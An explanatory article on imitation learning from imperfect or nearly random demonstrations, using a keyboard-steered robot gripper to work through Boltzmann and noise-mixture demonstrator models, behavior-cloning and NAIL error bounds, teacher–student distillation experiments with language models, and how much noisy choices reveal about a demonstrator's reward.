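# Should imitation learning assume an optimal demonstrator? Learning what people intend from poor and nearly random demonstrations

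## How machines learn from demonstrations, and what "optimal" assumes

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns a skill from recordings of someone performing it. In the main alternative, reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. For many tasks, nobody knows how to define a good score, but plenty of people can do the task. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives driving and knot-tying as examples. It lists ALVINN, a 1980s Carnegie Mellon project in which a small neural network turned images into driving commands, among the earliest successes. Language models also learn partly by imitation. Developers train them on questions paired with good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li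 and colleagues, 2025) argues that this step is exactly an imitation learning problem.

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), defines the field as learning to act by observing and imitating one or more "proficient agents". Much of the literature makes the stronger assumption that recorded demonstrations are samples of the best possible behavior. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis acknowledge that real recordings are often worse than this, because people get tired or distracted, some lack the skill, and flawless recordings are expensive.

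### A gripper, two objects and four keys

Suppose an operator uses a keyboard to steer a robot's gripper over a table marked out in squares. The table holds a mug and a screwdriver, and the operator wants one of them. Each key press moves the gripper one square left, right, forward or back, and a computer records the press and the gripper's position at that moment. A learning program later has to steer the gripper itself using these recordings, without being told which object the operator wanted.

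The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the squares occupied by the gripper and the two objects. An *action* is one of the four moves. A *demonstration*, or trajectory, is the recorded sequence of states and moves in one attempt. The *horizon* H is the number of decisions in an attempt, say 20. A *reward* is a number attached to each step that measures how well the attempt is going from the operator's point of view. The learner is never shown the rewards, which here are −1 for every move until the gripper stands over the wanted object and 0 from then on, so that short routes score best.

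A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value, J, is the total reward it earns on average over the H steps, and an *optimal policy* is one with the highest J. A task can have many optimal policies. If the mug is two squares ahead and three to the left, two forward moves and three left moves will reach it in any order, which gives ten equally good routes. Which policies are optimal also depends on the reward. If the task were to fetch a screwdriver from the other end of the table, the same ten routes would be poor.

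Learning can be *offline*, from a fixed set of recordings, or *online*, with the learner also acting during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study a form of online learning in which the demonstrator remains available to supply the right action for each state the learner reaches. The gripper's operator has gone home, so the learner has only the recordings and cannot ask which object the operator meant.

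### Copying the moves or inferring the goal

*Behavior cloning* treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning, in which a program adjusts a policy to predict the recorded move from each recorded state. In the simplest version that Foster and colleagues write out, the program searches a given class of policies for the one that disagrees with the fewest recorded moves. Practical systems often use the logarithmic loss instead, which penalizes a policy more the less probability it gives to the recorded move. The procedure takes no account of mugs or screwdrivers. If the operator went left from some square, the clone learns to go left from there. Unlike in photo labeling, each prediction affects the next input, so a small error can carry the gripper to squares that no recording covers. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) states that behavior cloning is still the backbone of robot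 manipulation, and that the recent systems and large data collections built on it all assume demonstrations worth imitating.

In *inverse reinforcement learning* the program looks for a reward function that would explain the recorded behavior, then computes a policy that does well under that reward. The gripper has two candidate rewards, one for reaching the mug and one for reaching the screwdriver. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the contrast as one between "how" the demonstrator acts and "why"; Osa and colleagues interpret the recovered reward as the demonstrator's intent. The goal "get to the mug" also still applies if someone moves the mug to a new square, whereas a clone may have no recordings from that arrangement to go on. In an example from Osa and colleagues, a reward for stable footholds lets a four-legged robot choose its steps on new terrain. A list of key presses doesn't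 show the reward directly, so the program needs a behavioral model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator's wants lead to actions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes inferring the reward as inverting that model.

### Four assumptions about the demonstrator

Papers in the field routinely call the demonstrator an "expert". The word covers at least four different assumptions.

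**Every action is optimal.** Joshi and colleagues define an optimal demonstrator as one who earns the highest reward that any policy could earn, which amounts to choosing only among the best available actions. The operator may take any of the ten routes to the mug but may not make mistakes. Read strictly, the definition implies that a single step backward would prove the operator did not want the mug. Early work on inverse reinforcement learning made this assumption, though Osa and colleagues soften it to "(approximately) optimal". They also point out that a person may act optimally on information the robot lacks. If someone walks around an obstacle the robot cannot detect, the robot learns to make the same detour even when nothing is in the way.

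**Actions are noisily optimal.** Here the demonstrator prefers better actions but does not always take them. The usual form is the Boltzmann model:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b)), with the sum running over all available actions b

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the demonstrator favors better actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows without limit, the probability of a suboptimal action approaches zero. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) write in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that several research groups arrived at this model at about the same time for different reasons. Their own version uses a "soft" Q that also allows for noise in the demonstrator's later moves.

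If the wanted object is d squares straight ahead of the gripper, going forward leads to a total reward of −d. Each of the other three moves leads to −(d + 2), because the operator loses one step on the wrong move and another undoing it. The probability of going forward is then 1 / (1 + 3·exp(−2β)), which is 71 percent at β = 1 and 95 percent at β = 2. Many papers leave β out of the formula, which, as Ghosal and colleagues observe, implicitly sets it to 1. This is a stronger assumption than it looks, because the meaning of β = 1 depends on the units of the reward.

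**The data mix optimal and non-optimal actions.** Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, imagine training a basketball player from professional game footage, in which teams lose the ball 14.3 times a game. Some of what the camera catches is right and some is wrong. They write the frequency of each state-action pair x in the data as

p(x) = α · p_opt(x) + (1 − α) · p_non(x)

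where α is the share that comes from an optimal policy and p_non describes everything else. The bad part can take any form at all. In exchange, the learner needs some way of telling the parts apart, and Wu and colleagues use a confidence score r(x), the probability that a given pair came from the optimal policy. With correct scores, Bayes' rule recovers the optimal part by reweighting the data: p_opt(x) = r(x) · p(x) / α.

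Foster and colleagues stress that their "expert" can be any policy and need not be optimal. They mainly assume that the class of policies available to the learner includes the demonstrator's own. They judge the learner by how far its performance falls short of the demonstrator's, J(demonstrator) − J(learner), so a robot gripper that performs exactly as badly as its human operator did gets a perfect score.

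### Matching the demonstrator and serving the demonstrator's intent

As that last measure shows, "imitation" can mean either matching what the demonstrator did or doing what the demonstrator was trying to do. The second meaning requires following the *intended policy*, which the recorded actions may not show.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis favor matching the demonstrator. They write that the main objective is "to replicate the expert's behavior, not to discover new or superior strategies", and they present methods that improve on a flawed demonstrator as exceptions that go beyond the basic definition. Sometimes the model needs to reproduce the flaws. They describe one project that modeled medicated and unmedicated drivers with attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder separately, in order to tell which group a driver's behavior resembled, and correcting the driving would have defeated that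 purpose. Joshi and colleagues take the opposite view for question answering. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording and punctuation, and a person who asks for one doesn't need it to reproduce a particular author's habits.

If the demonstrator is optimal, the choice hardly matters. Suppose the operator wants the mug and acts optimally for that goal. The operator's policy then has the highest possible J, so any policy that matches it has the highest possible J too, and a perfect copy does what the operator wanted without anyone having worked out what that was. This is the main attraction of assuming optimality. (The implication runs one way only. A learner that always goes forward before it goes left serves an operator who mixed the two perfectly well, and matches that operator badly.)

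When the demonstrator makes mistakes, the two aims differ. A perfect copy falls as far short of the optimum as the demonstrator did. To do better, the learner has to follow the recordings in some places and depart from them in others. To tell which recorded moves the demonstrator intended, it needs an assumption about how the mistakes arose.

### Nearly random demonstrations

The simplest such assumption uses a *noise level* η, the share of actions that come from a noise distribution instead of the intended policy:

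P(a | s) = (1 − η) · P_intended(a | s) + η · P_noise(a | s)

Researchers who deliberately degrade demonstrations often do it this way. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025), for instance, a random action replaces the policy's choice with a fixed probability. If the gripper's noise picks all four keys equally often, it picks the intended key a quarter of the time, so even at η = 1 the operator sometimes presses the right one. The table gives the resulting shares when the wanted object is straight ahead, along with the β that would produce them in the Boltzmann model.

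| Noise level η | Forward (intended) | Each of the other three moves | Equivalent β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | infinite |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 12.5% | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 32.5% | 22.5% | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 25.75% | 24.75% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 0 |

Demonstrations are *nearly random* when η is close to 1 or β is close to 0, so that the intended action is only slightly more likely than chance. For example, when η = 0.99 and the object is straight ahead, a demonstrator who makes twenty key presses will press the forward key an average of 0.2 more times than each other key. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations through Dynamics Evaluation* (Bu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses "nearly random" to describe how any human demonstration may look.

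The match between η and β in the table holds only for this one situation. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) notes that lowering β from infinity to zero takes behavior from optimal to random by a different path than mixing in random actions does. If there is a glass on the square to the gripper's left, and knocking it over loses 10 points, the operator with η = 0.9 still presses left 22.5 percent of the time. The Boltzmann operator with β = 0.18 does so about 4 percent of the time, because in that model mistakes that lose more points are rarer. Which model better describes a tired person at a console is an empirical question.

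Both parameters describe *independent slips*. Whether one press goes wrong doesn't depend on whether the previous one did, and slips in different directions tend to cancel out as recordings accumulate.

*Systematic errors* repeat in the same direction. An operator who misjudges depth on the screen may stop one square short every time, and recording more demonstrations would not correct the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) models such errors separately from noise. Each demonstrator has their own distorted version of the true reward, r + ε, and chooses noisily based on it. The distortion ε represents a lasting misjudgment of what is worth doing, while β describes how noisily the demonstrator acts on that judgment.

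*Wrong beliefs about how the controls work* can also cause bad demonstrations. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) list them alongside random noise and known psychological biases. Their motivating case, which is close to the gripper, is that people who operate a robot arm remotely often find its controls unintuitive. They also cite a classic finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how objects will move. A person who misunderstands the machine can choose every action sensibly and still perform badly. Suppose the left and right keys do the opposite of what the operator thinks. An operator who wants the object on the right will repeatedly press the key that moves the gripper left, and each press would be optimal if the controls worked as the operator believes. Reddy and colleagues therefore distinguish the action a person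 took from the intended action, which is the one the person would have taken with perfect knowledge of the controls.

More data will not average away a false belief either, but a learner that knows the operator has the keys backwards can work out what every press was meant to do. The false belief is hard to detect, because a long run of left moves fits an operator who wants the object on the left and understands the keys just as well as one who wants it on the right and has them backwards. Reddy and colleagues therefore first record people on tasks whose goal is already known.

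## What the mathematics says about copying a noisy demonstrator

A learner can fall short of what the demonstrator intended because the demonstrator fell short too, or because the learner copied badly. If π* is the intended policy, the two losses add up exactly:

J(π*) − J(learner) = [J(π*) − J(demonstrator)] + [J(demonstrator) − J(learner)]

The first bracket is the demonstrator's own shortfall and the second is the copying error. More recordings help the learner estimate more accurately what the demonstrator does, which reduces the copying error but not the demonstrator's shortfall.

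Suppose the wanted object is ten squares straight ahead of the gripper and the operator has twenty key presses. The intended policy reaches it in ten moves, for a total reward of −10. An operator with a noise level of η = 0.9 almost never reaches it in time and scores close to the worst possible total of −20. A perfect copy of this operator has a copying error of zero but still scores about ten points lower than the intended policy. To do better than the operator, the learner needs a negative copying error.

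### How fast the copying error shrinks

Foster and colleagues, whose demonstrator can be good or bad, prove a bound on the copying error of behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss. The total reward of an attempt has to lie between 0 and R, and the learner's class of policies, Π, has to be finite as well as include the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, then after n recordings, with probability at least 1 − δ,

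J(demonstrator) − J(learner) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The logarithm of |Π|, the number of policies in the class, measures how much the learner has to find out. If the table is a ten-by-ten grid with the objects in fixed places, a policy assigns one of four keys to each of the 100 squares, so there are 4^100 policies and the logarithm is about 139. For R = 1 and δ = 0.05 the bound is about 1,140/n, so about 11,400 recordings guarantee a score within 0.1 of the operator's. The bound covers the worst case, and an easy task may need far fewer recordings.

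The horizon H does not appear in the formula, which surprised people in the field. Older analyses counted the clone's errors step by step and treated each one as able to ruin the rest of the attempt, so the error could grow with the square of the horizon. Foster and colleagues look at whole attempts instead. The clone and the demonstrator pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that an attempt contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them is steering, and it can be estimated from the recordings. A disagreement can lower the total reward by at most R, however early it comes. The horizon can still enter indirectly, through R or through the size of the class. In tests with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider, the copying error did not grow as the attempts got longer. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where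 longer strings need a more complicated policy.

A demonstrator who acts partly at random is harder to match. The bound then becomes, up to a constant factor,

√(σ² · log(|Π|/δ) / n) + R · log(n) · log(|Π|/δ) / n

Here σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices matter. It is the sum, over the steps of an attempt, of the average squared difference between the value of the state and the value of the action the demonstrator happened to choose. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, collect the known results on how many recordings are needed for a copying error of ε. The number grows as 1/ε for demonstrators who don't randomize and as σ²/ε² for those who do. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes ten times as many recordings in the first case and a hundred times as many in the second.

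The learner gets the fast rate from an optimal demonstrator, even one whose choices vary. An operator who chooses at random among ten equally short routes has σ² = 0, because every choice is worth the same. Random slips that reduce reward make σ² positive. A sloppy operator therefore falls further short of optimal and, in general, is also slower to copy. Foster and colleagues show that the slow rate is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the learner can keep asking the demonstrator what to do.

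### Learning what counts as a good answer

The guarantee for behavior cloning requires the demonstrator's policy to belong to a manageable class. For written answers to questions, this means modeling how particular people phrase their solutions. Joshi and colleagues instead propose a manageable class of *reward functions* that includes one that scores answers correctly, and they don't restrict the demonstrator. They treat a complete answer as a single action, so H = 1, and the learner has only recordings.

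When the demonstrator is optimal, assuming a small class of possible rewards is strictly weaker than assuming a small class of possible policies. Any class of policies can be converted into a class of rewards that is no larger, by matching each policy with the reward that marks as correct exactly the answers the policy might give. Converting rewards into policies can produce a much larger class. If a question has ten correct answers, a demonstrator might use any of 1,023 different selections from them, and each further question with ten correct answers multiplies the number of possibilities by 1,023.

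Under the weaker assumption, choosing the policy that makes the recordings most likely can fail completely, even if the demonstrator is never wrong. In one example, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rewards. The first counts only 0 as correct on every question, and the second counts both answers as correct. If the first is the true reward, every demonstration is a 0, which fits both candidates. The chosen policy then answers 0 on the recorded questions, but on a new question it may give any answer that either candidate allows, including 1, and no amount of data will rule that out.

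Joshi and colleagues prove that learning can still fail when the only policies allowed are those that spread their answers evenly over everything a candidate reward calls correct. Suppose 101 answers to a question are correct and the demonstrator always gives the same one. A rival reward accepts 100 answers, and only the demonstrator's is really correct. A policy that spreads its answers evenly over the rival's list gives the demonstrator's answer a probability of 1/100, compared with 1/101 for the true list. The rival therefore has the higher likelihood however many recordings there are, and a learner that matches it is right one time in a hundred.

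The method that works keeps a weight for every candidate reward, starting at 1. For each question in the data, the learner gives the answer whose supporting candidates have the most total weight, then looks at the demonstration. It drops every candidate that marks the demonstration wrong and doubles the weight of every candidate that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer. The learner never finds out whether its answer was right. In the example with two answers, both candidates support 0 and only one supports 1, so the learner always answers 0.

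The proof is short. At each mistake, the learner's answer had at least as much weight as the demonstrated one, so the doubling never adds more than the dropping removes, and the total weight never grows. The true reward is never dropped, and its weight doubles at every mistake, so after M mistakes its weight is 2^M. That cannot exceed the original total weight, which equals the number of candidates. With a million candidates, the learner therefore makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how many questions it faces.

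Dropping a candidate after a single contrary example is only safe if the demonstrator is always right. One typo would eliminate the truth. For imperfect demonstrators, Joshi and colleagues lower the weights gradually, in proportion to how bad the demonstrated answer looks under each candidate. If Δ is the average amount by which the demonstrator misses the best available reward, m is the number of demonstrations and |R| is the number of candidate rewards, the copying error is at most, up to constants,

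√(Δ · log|R| / m) + log|R| / m

When Δ = 0, this gives the fast 1/m rate. As Δ grows, the square-root term dominates and the rate slows to 1/√m. Ignoring constants, 10,000 demonstrations per unit of log|R| give an error of 0.0001 for a perfect demonstrator and about 0.005 for one who misses a quarter of the reward. The second learner still aims only to match its demonstrator, so it may fall short of the best possible answers by 0.25 plus 0.005, with most of that gap coming from the demonstrator's own mistakes rather than the slower rate.

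### Taking the commonest move

Nothing so far gets past the demonstrator's own shortfall. If the mistakes are independent slips, a simple vote can.

Suppose again that the object is ten squares straight ahead. The operator always means to go forward until level with it, and slips hit all four keys equally often. At η = 0.9, each recorded move is the intended one with probability 0.325 and each of the other three with probability 0.225. A clone that reproduces these frequencies for ten steps makes 3.25 forward moves and 2.25 backward moves on average, so it ends up about one square ahead, with some drift to the side. Its chance of going forward ten times in a row is 0.325^10, or about 1 in 76,000. If the learner instead treats the rarer moves in the same recordings as mistakes and takes the most common move in each square, it goes forward ten times and reaches the object.

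The learner needs enough visits to each square to tell which move is commonest. In n visits, forward leads any one rival key by n(1 − η) presses on average. If p is the probability of the forward key and q that of the rival, the variance of this lead is n · (p + q − (1 − η)²). There are three rivals, and giving each of them a chance of one in sixty keeps the total risk of error at 5 percent. On the usual normal approximation, the average lead then has to be 2.13 standard deviations, which gives

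n = 2.13² · (p + q − (1 − η)²) / (1 − η)²

This comes to about 9 visits at η = 0.5, about 250 at η = 0.9 and about 23,000 at η = 0.99. For high noise levels the formula is close to 2.3/(1 − η)², so if the demonstrator is ten times closer to purely random, the learner needs a hundred times as much data. At η = 1 no amount of data is enough.

On a table with 100 squares, 250 visits to each square take 25,000 key presses, or about seven hours at one press a second. At η = 0.99, it would take 2.3 million presses, or 27 days without a break. These totals assume that visits are spread evenly, but real visits cluster around the starting position. At 95 percent confidence per square, the learner also gets the wrong move on about five squares in a hundred. To get all ten squares of a route right with 95 percent confidence, it needs about 465 visits to each at η = 0.9. Pooling similar squares, as a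 neural network does, can greatly reduce these numbers.

An operator's intent is harder to infer when more than one move is good. If forward and left are equally good and the operator picks between them at random, each has a probability of 0.275 at η = 0.9. Their lead over the bad moves is half what a single best move would have, and the number of visits needed to identify a good move can almost quadruple.

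The vote also works for Boltzmann demonstrators, because they choose the best action more often than any other whenever β is above 0. This may be one reason a chess model could beat the players whose games it learned from.

### Why long tasks are worse

The calculation assumes that the operator keeps visiting the squares that matter. This is reasonable on an open table, because a wrong press can be undone. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study the general case. Their demonstrator is again a mixture with noise level η, (1 − η)π* + ην, and they compare the learner with the clean policy π*. They are motivated partly by language models that write long chains of reasoning, where one mistake can spoil everything after it.

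A learner that knows η and ν and has only recordings should add the known noise to each candidate policy π, rather than fit π to the data directly. It then finds the noisy version that makes the recordings most likely and uses the clean version of that policy. When slips are uniform and the intended policy has one move per state, as in the gripper example, this amounts to taking the most common recorded move in each state.

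To state how well this works, they use the squared Hellinger distance D between the attempts that two policies produce. It is 0 if the attempts look exactly alike and 1 if they never coincide. When the intended policy doesn't randomize, the learner's shortfall from it is at most a constant times R times this distance. With n recordings, again up to constants,

D(π*, learner) ≤ (1 − η)^−(H+2) · log(|Π|/δ) / n

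The last part is the usual rate for clean data. The first part is the factor due to the noise, which grows exponentially with the horizon. The table gives this factor for attempts of 20 steps, next to the corresponding factor for a learner that can query the demonstrator again.

| Noise level η | Recordings only, (1 − η)^−22 | Demonstrator still available, (1 − η)^−2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
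| 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 135 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 million | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10^22 | 100 |

The trouble starts once η is well above 1/H, that is, once a typical attempt contains several slips.

No offline method can avoid the exponential growth in the worst case. Sriraman and colleagues prove this with a task in which the right action leads to the next step and any other action leads to a state with no way back. Two candidate policies agree at every step except the last. Without noise they always end differently, so a single clean recording would show which one the demonstrator intended. But if every slip before the last step leads to the state with no way back, a noisy recording reaches the last step with a probability of only (1 − η)^(H−1). All the other recordings look the same under both policies, so they don't help tell the two apart.

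Finding the most common move at the last step takes a number of visits proportional to (1 − η)^−2, and each visit takes (1 − η)^−(H−1) recordings on average. The number of recordings needed is therefore proportional to (1 − η)^−(H+1). Their lower bound has the same exponent, while the upper bound above has one more factor of 1 − η.

Suppose the gripper must carry the mug along a shelf ten squares long at η = 0.9. If slips are uniform over the four keys, about one recording in 25,000 reaches the tenth square, so collecting 250 visits there takes about six million recordings. If slips always hit a wrong key, one recording in a billion gets that far. The harm from nearly random demonstrations therefore depends heavily on whether the task allows recovery from mistakes.

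### Asking the demonstrator again

Noise does less harm online, where the demonstrator supplies an action for each state the learner reaches. The answers are just as noisy as before, but a slip spoils only one answer instead of the rest of the attempt, because it no longer decides which state comes next. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the penalty for noise then falls to (1 − η)^−2, regardless of the horizon, for intended policies that don't randomize. This is the same growth as in the vote over key presses.

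The algorithm, NAIL (noise-robust aggregation for imitation learning), starts with equal weights on all candidate policies. In each round, it acts according to the weighted mixture of candidates and gets an action from the noisy demonstrator at every state it visits. It then adds the known noise to each candidate, computes how probable the demonstrator's actions are under each noisy candidate, and shifts weight toward the candidates that predicted them best. After n rounds, it returns the mixture from a randomly chosen round.

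NAIL also works when the intended policy itself randomizes, but it needs more rounds. To reach a distance of ε, it needs a number of rounds proportional to H² · log|Π| / ((1 − η)² · ε²). On some tasks any algorithm needs about ηH / ((1 − η)² · ε²) rounds, so the dependence on 1 − η cannot improve, though one factor of H may be avoidable. A randomized policy is harder to learn because noise can hide its rare actions. Suppose one candidate policy never presses a key and another presses it 1 percent of the time. It takes few clean recordings to tell them apart, but if slips hit that key half the time, the extra 1 percent is hard to see.

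Asking again helps when the goal is to learn the clean policy behind noisy recordings. Foster and colleagues found that it brings no general advantage, but they measure the learner against the demonstrator as recorded, and a noisy recording is a good sample of noisy behavior.

### Two experiments with noisy teachers

Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea on language models, with a teacher model as the demonstrator and a student model as the learner. They compared behavior cloning on recorded teacher answers with four methods in which the student writes text and the teacher is used to give feedback on it. Two were standard versions of *on-policy distillation*, in which the student picks each next token (a word, part of a word or symbol) at random according to its own probabilities. The other two were practical variants of NAIL, in which the student always picks its most probable token. Each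 method had a "forward" version, in which the student learns to predict tokens sampled from the teacher, and a "reverse" version, in which the student proposes tokens and the teacher's probabilities are used to score them.

The first task was adding 31 numbers modulo 7 while writing down every running total. The clean teacher was almost perfect. The noisy teacher slipped with probability η = 0.2 at each total, writing a digit drawn uniformly from all seven, and after its first wrong total everything it wrote was random. Only about 0.29 percent of its recordings, some 9,000 out of 3 million, had no errors. Behavior cloning and standard distillation learned nothing from the noisy recordings, while both NAIL variants reached perfect accuracy. With the clean teacher, behavior cloning learned fastest.

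This noise is deliberately harsh. It turns every slip into a fall from the shelf, the case where the theory predicts that recordings fail. The contrast was weaker with shorter sums and less noise, and behavior cloning sometimes learned faster from slightly noisy recordings than from clean ones. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that this happens because a few slips expose the learner to unusual states.

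The second task was GSM-8K, a collection of school math word problems. The teacher was a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, and the student was a version with 270 million. Noise came from the *temperature*, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities as it rises, like 1/β in the Boltzmann model.

| Model | Accuracy on GSM-8K |
|---|---|
| Teacher at temperature 1 ("clean") | 59.89% |
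| Teacher at temperature 4 ("noisy") | 0% |
| Student before training | 9.09% |
| Student after forward distillation or forward NAIL, clean teacher | about 40% |
| Student after behavior cloning or standard distillation, noisy teacher | 0% |
| Student after NAIL, noisy teacher | above 9.09% |

At temperature 4, the teacher's answers often broke down into strings of random characters, and students that copied them lost even the ability they started with. In the appendix to Sriraman and colleagues' paper, students trained with either NAIL variant score above the untrained student's 9.09 percent and are still improving when training ends. According to the main text, only the reverse variant stays effective. The final scores appear as curves without exact figures, so they are evidence that the students learned something, but not that they became good at the task.

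A model can learn something useful from a teacher that never gets a problem right because temperature changes the probabilities of the tokens but not their order. After a sensible beginning, the teacher's preferred next token is the same at temperature 4 as at temperature 1. The teacher scores 0 percent because it makes hundreds of noisy choices in a row. When the student writes its most probable tokens, it gives the teacher sensible beginnings to comment on, and the comments reveal the teacher's preferences one token at a time. Standard distillation also uses the teacher's preferences, but after beginnings that the student's own random choices have already damaged.

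Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, give a different reason why asking the teacher again helps, which is that the student may be unable to represent the teacher's policy. They made teachers by improving a model with reinforcement learning, then trained students that started from the same original model and so could represent their teachers' policies. On arithmetic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems, students that learned only from recordings matched their teachers, and on-policy distillation added neither accuracy nor speed. Recordings fell well short when the student could not represent the teacher. The researchers prove that this gap can arise even at H = 1, where errors have no time to build up, because the teacher may hardly ever give the kind of answer that a limited student could learn.

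The two accounts are compatible, but they affect how to read the GSM-8K result. That student was about a quarter of its teacher's size, and every method with live comments beat behavior cloning even when the teacher was noise-free, so part of the advantage there probably has nothing to do with noise. The addition task is better evidence for the noise account, since behavior cloning did well on it until the teacher became noisy.

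### When the noise is unknown, or leans one way

A learner rarely knows η and ν, and without them the intended policy may be impossible to recover even from unlimited data. For example, an operator who intends to press left in some square but slips to the right half the time produces the same recordings as one who intends to press right but slips to the left half the time.

Sriraman and colleagues rule this out with two assumptions. The intended policy has a single action in each state, and the noise gives no action a probability above some limit ρ. The intended action then has a probability of at least 1 − η, and every other action has at most ηρ. The intended action is certain to be the commonest if 1 − η is larger than ηρ, or equivalently if

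η(1 + ρ) < 1

Under this condition, a variant of NAIL that always takes the most probable action under its current mixture recovers the intended policy without knowing η or ν. For a given accuracy, it needs a number of rounds proportional to log|Π| / (1 − η(1 + ρ))², where η is the highest noise level it has to allow for. The term 1 − η(1 + ρ) is the guaranteed lead of the intended action, so the amount of data needed again grows with the inverse square of the lead.

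For a gripper with four keys and uniform slips, ρ is 1/4 and the condition requires η to be below 0.8. The vote still succeeds at η = 0.9 because uniform slips also land on the intended key a quarter of the time, which the general condition does not assume. For a language model whose slips spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, ρ is 1/50,000 and η can be almost 1. When ρ = 1, every slip can go to the same wrong key, so η has to stay below one half.

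That last case is a systematic error. Suppose an operator who means to go forward presses left 60 percent of the time, perhaps because the keyboard is badly placed. The noise level is only 0.6, much lower than in the earlier example, but left is now the most common move, so it wins the vote. More data makes the vote more likely to be wrong. Forward has a 13 percent chance of winning by luck after 20 visits to a square, but less than a 2 percent chance after 100. If the same noise were spread evenly over all four keys, forward would be far ahead, with 55 percent of the presses against 15 percent for each other key.

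The vote also fails for the operator who has the left and right keys backwards, because every vote on a sideways move is for the wrong direction. The learner would have to use more than the vote counts, for instance by inferring the reward together with the operator's mistakes.

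## What the mathematics says about inferring the goal

To infer what an operator wants when they have the left and right keys backwards, inverse reinforcement learning needs the right model of how they turn goals into key presses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this process the *planner*. It maps a reward to a policy and includes all of the operator's skill, habits and mistakes.

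Assuming that the demonstrator is optimal is one way to specify the planner. Suppose the mug lies straight to the left of the gripper and the screwdriver straight to the right. If the operator is optimal, a single left press proves that they want the mug. In the Boltzmann model, the same press multiplies the odds in favor of the mug by exp(2β), which is 7.4 at β = 1 and 1.2 at β = 0.1. Without any assumption about the planner, the press is no evidence for either object.

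### What perfect behavior leaves open

Even when we know the planner, many rewards may fit the demonstrations. An optimal operator presses the same keys whether each move deducts 1 point or 5. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because every policy is then optimal.

Multiplying all rewards by five does no harm, since a robot that maximizes either version behaves the same way, but other ambiguities matter more. Suppose a glass stands on the direct route to the mug, and going around it takes two extra moves. An optimal operator goes around whenever the penalty for breaking the glass is more than 2 points, so the recordings look the same whether the penalty is 3 points or 3,000. On another table, where the detour takes thirty extra moves, a robot that maximizes reward would break the glass if the penalty were 3 points and go around it if the penalty were 3,000.

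A learner could identify the goal by watching an optimal demonstrator in enough different environments. The operator would have to work on tables with longer and longer detours until they drove through the glass instead. A learner with recordings from only one table can't identify the goal this way.

### How much one noisy choice reveals

An operator who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal the cost of a glass on a single table. Suppose two routes are equally long, but route B knocks over d more glasses than route A, and the operator minds each glass by w points. A perfect operator takes route A for any positive w. A Boltzmann operator takes it with probability

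p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βwd))

The more the operator minds, the rarer the mistakes, so the frequency of mistakes is a measurement of w.

*Fisher information* expresses how precise that measurement is. It is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the observed choice, with respect to the unknown number. If the operator takes route A, the slope of log p is βd(1 − p). If the operator takes route B, the slope of log(1 − p) is −βdp. Weighting the two squares by their probabilities gives

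I = p · β²d²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) · β²d²p² = β²d²p(1 − p)

After n independent choices, the standard error of the best estimate of w is roughly 1/√(nI). Reducing the standard error to 0.1 therefore takes about 100/I choices. In the table, w and d are both 1.

| β | Takes the better route | Information per choice | Choices for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0025 | 40,000 |
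| 1 | 73.1% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 0.44 | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | 22,000 |

The information peaks where βwd is about 2.4, when the operator gets about eleven choices in twelve right. An operator at β = 10 chooses the worse route only once in about 22,000 choices, so the learner rarely sees an informative mistake. When the operator is nearly random, the information is close to β²d²/4, so an operator ten times closer to random has to make a hundred times as many choices to provide the same information. This is the same increase as for voting on key presses.

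So we can learn more from a moderately noisy demonstrator than from a perfect one, but very little from a nearly random one. Noise helps only in estimating how much better one route is than another, and it always makes it harder to tell which route is better. At β = 10, one choice by the operator almost certainly identifies the better route, whereas at β = 0.1 it takes about 1,100 choices to be 95 percent sure.

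The calculation also assumes that the learner knows β. The formula for p contains only the product βw, so a careful operator who cares little about glasses can make the same choices as a careless one who cares a lot. If the learner does not know β, it can still compare weights, such as the penalty for a glass and the penalty for a move, because β multiplies both.

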